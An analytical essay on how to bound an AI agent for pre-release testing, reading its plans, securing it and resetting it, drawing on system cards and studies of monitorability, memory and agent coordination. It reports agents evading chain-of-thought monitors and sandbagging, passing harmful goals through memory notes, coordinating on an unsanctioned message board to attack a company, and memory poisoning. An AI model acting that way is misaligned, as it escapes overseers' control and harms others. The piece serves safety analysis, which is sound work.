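A test before release should predict what the agent will do once people use it. The prediction may fail if the tester leaves out something that affects the agent's behaviour, so the test should include every part whose change would alter the behaviour being tested. This rule is the bottom-up half of mutual manipulability, applied to a behaviour chosen in advance.

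Even a short text can be such a part. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from OpenAI, describes a test of several models in realistic office software, where ambiguous instructions gave them chances to do harm. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to ask the user for approval.

| Harmful outcomes | Without the policy | With the policy |
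|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all kinds | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all kinds | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy more than halved Sol's overall rate without changing its weights, but made little difference to Astra's rate. A tester therefore has to change parts of the agent to find out which ones matter, because a diagram of the agent doesn't show this.

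Under the European Union's AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The Act's definition of a system allows for adaptation after deployment. The repair agent can adapt through its notes even though its weights stay the same, so testing the model alone would not show how the agent adapts.

OpenAI's system card reports many tests of the model without the safeguards that surround it in use, such as software that blocks harmful requests. OpenAI does this to check that the model behaves acceptably by itself. This is sensible because a safeguard can fail, and a score for the whole system doesn't show what would happen then. But a score for the model alone doesn't predict how often users will encounter harm.

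The same model may also need new tests when its harness changes, since Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much between harnesses. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside the model. Later in September, OpenAI released "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers, and added an appendix about them to the system card. Dots use Astra in a different harness, and OpenAI repeated many of its tests in that harness. Most results were similar to those for Codex.

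One new test gave dots a series of related tasks in the same environment. The agent exceeded the scope of a task, for example by carrying information into an unrelated one, in 8.6 per cent of runs with seven tasks and 19.7 per cent of runs with twelve. Longer runs offer more chances to go wrong, but if every task had carried the same independent risk, the rate for twelve tasks would have been only about 14 per cent. What the agent retained from earlier tasks may explain some of the remaining increase, and tests of single tasks would not have revealed this effect.

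Taken literally, the criterion would include almost everything, because the repair agent would also behave differently if the user asked for something else or the bookkeeping program had another fault. A tester can treat the request and the fault as conditions to vary, and count as parts only what the developer or the firm supplies with the agent. The notes file belongs to both groups, because the file and the instruction to read it come with the agent but its contents change from job to job. The tester should therefore try many different versions of the contents, including false ones.

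### Reading what an agent is set to do

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) points out that a language model retains nothing between calls, so it has to re-create its goals from the latest prompt. If the repair agent makes a plan on the first day and still follows it on the second, something other than the model must have stored the plan. An analysis of what an agent is set to do should therefore include every store that carries plans between steps or sessions.

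Developers build some memory stores to keep an agent on its overall goal. Agents that choose the best action one step at a time tend to drift from that goal, and *From Storage to Experience* (2026) gives this as one reason developers added memory. Hu and colleagues likewise describe memories that hold an explicit account of the task, which the agent refines as it works.

Within a session, plans pass from step to step mainly through the chain of thought, which developers can monitor by having another model look for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring is more dependable if a model needs to write out its reasoning, since a model that merely tends to could stop doing so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that most tests don't distinguish between these two cases.

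*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) divides monitorability into legibility, whether a person can follow the text, and coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed. Poor coverage makes monitoring harder, and it also affects where to draw the boundary. A model may reach the same unwritten conclusion at every step, because it has the same weights and nearly the same text each time. If so, an analyst would have to examine its activations as well as the text.

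OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes largely from such adversarial tests. But *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI reporting a decrease in monitorability on its standard evaluations too, and The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company calling the decrease "substantial".

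This makes one of OpenAI's other results harder to interpret. In a simulation of programming work by its own staff, Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by judging the chain of thought, so Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its chain of thought reveals less. That can't explain all of Astra's improvement, because Astra also did better on tests that examined actions. In one of them, Sol attacked systems outside its assigned task in 55.4 per cent of runs, and Astra never did.

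Some people have speculated that Astra uses a looped architecture, in which text passes through the same layers of the network several times before the model produces each token. This allows more computation that never appears in the chain of thought. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) examined whether looping makes models harder to monitor. They gave models a hint and had a monitor check whether the chain of thought showed that the model had relied on the hint.

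Their score allows for correct answers that the model would have given anyway. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in a share *p* of attempts without the hint and a larger share *q* with it. At least (*q* − *p*)/*q* of its correct answers with the hint are then due to the hint. If the monitor detects reliance on the hint in a share *d* of those correct answers, the score is

*d* ÷ ((*q* − *p*)/*q*), up to a maximum of 1

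For example, if the hint raises the model's success rate from 40 to 80 per cent, at least half of its correct answers are due to the hint. A monitor that detects reliance in 30 per cent of all correct answers scores 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent.

The researchers told a small looped model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, to conceal its use of the hint. When they increased its loops from four to eight, its monitorability score fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science questions. But scores were fairly stable on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were not generally harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. More hidden computation can therefore reduce monitorability on some tasks, but these results don't explain the decrease in Astra.

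Monitoring works better when the monitor can read more of the record. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes tests that compare monitors with access to the chain of thought, the actions, or all messages. In OpenAI's tests of dots, Astra almost never evaded a specially designed monitor that could read the full record, although it had some success against the company's production monitor. If the repair agent ran on Codex, the firm could not read the full record, because Codex returns earlier reasoning to the model in encrypted form, and it would have to rely partly on OpenAI's monitoring.

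Plans can also survive from one session to the next in notes. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could pass a harmful goal to a later agent this way. In one of their 20 scenarios, an agent's instructions led it to regard a folder of team documents as a danger. Its task did not allow it to delete anything, so it wrote a note in its memory. A second agent, with ordinary instructions and an unrelated task that did allow deletion, read the note and deleted the team's only copy of the documents.

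Across ten models, goals passed from the first agent to the second and led to the harmful action in 58 per cent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal, and in 18 per cent when they described only its values. This never happened with neutral instructions. The researchers used an automated search to find instructions that produced the behaviour, so these figures don't indicate how often agents do this in practice. But an analyst could have examined the second agent's weights and instructions and found nothing wrong, because the harmful goal was only in its memory.

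A store can also carry plans between agents that nobody intended to connect. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes such a case from July. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with agents that it says it normally intends to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

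The agents used the board as a shared external memory. New agents read what earlier ones had found, and the agent that started the board passed its unfinished work to another agent with the same task. Someone who read only one agent's context window and files could have seen it following a plan without learning who made it. For the purpose of reading plans, the board was therefore inside the boundary of every agent that used it.

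### Protecting an agent from intruders

An intruder who wants to change what an agent does has to change something the agent reads or runs, so a security engineer should sort the agent's parts by who can write to them. This produces a ranking rather than a single boundary between inside and outside. Only the developer should be able to change the weights, and OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra's weights. The firm writes the repair agent's standing instructions. If the agent also had an email inbox, anyone could write to that.

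Models have become better at resisting hostile text. OpenAI ran 100 tests in which dots received 500 emails each, including 166 attacks, none of which succeeded. In tests with the company Gray Swan that allowed 15 attempts per scenario, attacks hidden in material the agent read had an estimated success rate of 8.5 per cent against Astra, down from 27.0 per cent against Sol. The remaining risk still depends on which parts strangers can write to.

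The ranking must account for how text moves between parts. The repair agent may be the only one that writes to its notes file, but a stranger can use memory poisoning to plant text there through a document the agent reads. The engineer should therefore trust each part no more than the least trusted writer whose text can reach it. The notes file then ranks no higher than the documentation, or no higher than a web page if the agent also searches the web.

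Sorting notes by who wrote them offers little protection when the agent itself writes the harmful ones, as it did in the experiments by Das and colleagues. The researchers also had another model judge each note by its text before the agent could store it, which reduced the success rate from 58 to 27 per cent. This check worked better for plainly harmful goals, where the rate fell from 48 to 14 per cent, than for goals that were wrong mainly because of their context, where it fell from 68 to 40 per cent.

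### Stopping or resetting an agent

An operator can stop the repair agent by shutting down its harness or by telling it to stop. OpenAI tested something similar by changing what a dot was allowed to do partway through a task. The dot adapted correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which its permissions changed explicitly.

It is harder to make sure the agent won't continue the old plan after a restart. A reset must therefore cover everything a fresh copy could use to resume that plan.

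Replacing the model isn't enough to reset an agent. Das and colleagues found that a new model can take up its predecessor's goal, even if the predecessor was less capable. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the harmful action in one of eight runs when the first agent was also Sol, but in five of eight when the first agent was GPT-5 Mini. The boundary for a reset can include an agent's notes and exclude its weights, even though the weights may seem the most obvious candidate for its core.

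Waiting isn't reliable either. The researchers added up to 100 unrelated sessions between the harmful note and the opportunity to act on it. In eight of the ten model and scenario combinations they tested, those sessions added many other notes to the memory. In five of these, the later agent still carried out the harmful action almost as often as it could have. The other three involved the most harmful goals, and in two of them an agent in an intervening session recognised something was wrong with the note.

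Removing the memory tool helped much more, but it didn't stop every plan. In the 156 combinations of model and scenario that the researchers compared directly, the success rate fell from 71 to 11 per cent. The first agent still wrote the goal in an ordinary file in 74 per cent of sessions, but the later agent often didn't find it.

OpenAI had already tried to remove a shared store before the attack on Hugging Face. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving notes for one another in an internal service since May. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but agents had a message board there again by 8 July.

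The agents may have come up with the new board independently rather than continuing an old plan, since they had similar tasks and opportunities. The earlier notes also date from training runs, and training may have built the habit into the weights. If so, deleting the stores could remove a particular plan but not the tendency to form similar ones, and OpenAI would have to retrain the model or change its environment.

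### The repair agent in all four tasks

The table applies the criteria to the repair agent, assuming that the firm clears the interpreter after each run and keeps a backup of the notes that the agent cannot open.

| Part | Testing | Reading plans | Who can write to it | Resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Inside | Outside | The model's developer | Outside |
| Context window | Inside | Inside | The model, the harness, the user and the authors of anything the agent reads | Inside |
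| Harness and standing instructions | Inside | Inside | The harness's developer and the firm | Outside, unless the agent can edit them |
| Interpreter | Inside | Outside | The firm, and the model during a run | Outside |
| Notes file | Inside | Inside | The model and anyone with access to the folder | Inside |
| Backup of the notes | Outside | Outside | The firm's backup software | Inside |
| Documentation | Inside | Outside | The bookkeeping program's maker | Outside |
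| Bookkeeping program | A condition to vary | Outside, unless the agent leaves notes in it | The firm's staff and the agent | Inside while the repair is unfinished |

For testing, the boundary should include the documentation, because a different rounding rule there would change the repair, but not the backup, which the agent never reads. For a reset, it should include the backup, because restoring it would bring the old plan back. The documentation can be left out of a reset because the agent doesn't record its plans there.

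Resetting the agent might not stop a repair it has started in the bookkeeping program, even if it left no notes there. A fresh copy might see the half-finished repair and complete it, much as the mud wasp resumes building from the state of its nest. To abandon the repair, the firm would also have to undo the changes.

A boundary that is too narrow can hide a danger. A tester who always starts the agent with an empty notes file won't see how the agent behaves after a week of work. An analyst who reads only the chain of thought can miss a plan stored in a file. An administrator who clears the memory but not the files can leave that plan in place.

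A boundary that is too wide often wastes effort. Deleting the documentation as part of a reset would destroy the firm's manual without removing any plan. Reading everything is also difficult. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Too wide a boundary can also be dangerous. If the firm treats the whole agent as one trusted unit, text from a stranger can have the same authority as the firm's own instructions. If a tester reports results only for the complete system, nobody may notice how much its safety depends on one part. A firm that saw only Sol's rate of 8.0 per cent might drop the confirmation policy without knowing that the rate would more than double.

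### Does this require a theory of mind?

None of the four criteria refers to a mind, and software engineers could have arrived at all of them without Clark and Chalmers's example of Otto. Engineers already test products in the form customers will use, trace how data moves between components, restrict who can write to each component, and check that old data doesn't survive a reset.

The extended mind thesis could even mislead safety analysts. Nobody would say that the repair agent remembers what is in a backup it cannot open, so an engineer who reset only the parts of the agent's mind would leave the backup unchanged. A tester also needs to know about any document that changes the agent's behaviour, even if the agent doesn't trust it the way a person trusts memory. If the thesis and the criteria give different boundaries, a safety analyst should follow the criteria.

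The best reply is to concede all this and defend the thesis only as a way to help engineers find stores that nobody has labelled as memory. Clark and Chalmers ask what a thing does for the thinker, not what it is or where it is. In these cases, the parts that carried plans included ordinary files and a message board in a service built for something else. A complete map of data flows would also include them, but it would list every other file and service the agent can reach, so the engineer would still have to decide which to examine first.

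The coupling conditions suggest that a safety analysis should start with the stores that the agent consults regularly, can reach easily and accepts without checking. The results of Das and colleagues fit this order. Harmful goals led to action much more often when the harness loaded the memory automatically than when the later agent had to find a file, and the researchers identify finding the file as the main obstacle.

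Whether an agent acts on what it reads matters, as well as what it can access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board containing instructions to act improperly. Two models, Sol and Astra, each found the board in at least 97.5 per cent of runs. Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs, whereas Astra never did. Because the models had almost equal access to the board, an engineer who ranked stores by access alone would have given it the same priority for both.

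An engineer could reply that ranking data by access and trust is also ordinary engineering. On this view, the coupling conditions are a convenient checklist for judging how strongly a store influences the agent, and using them doesn't commit anyone to the thesis that the store is part of the agent's mind.
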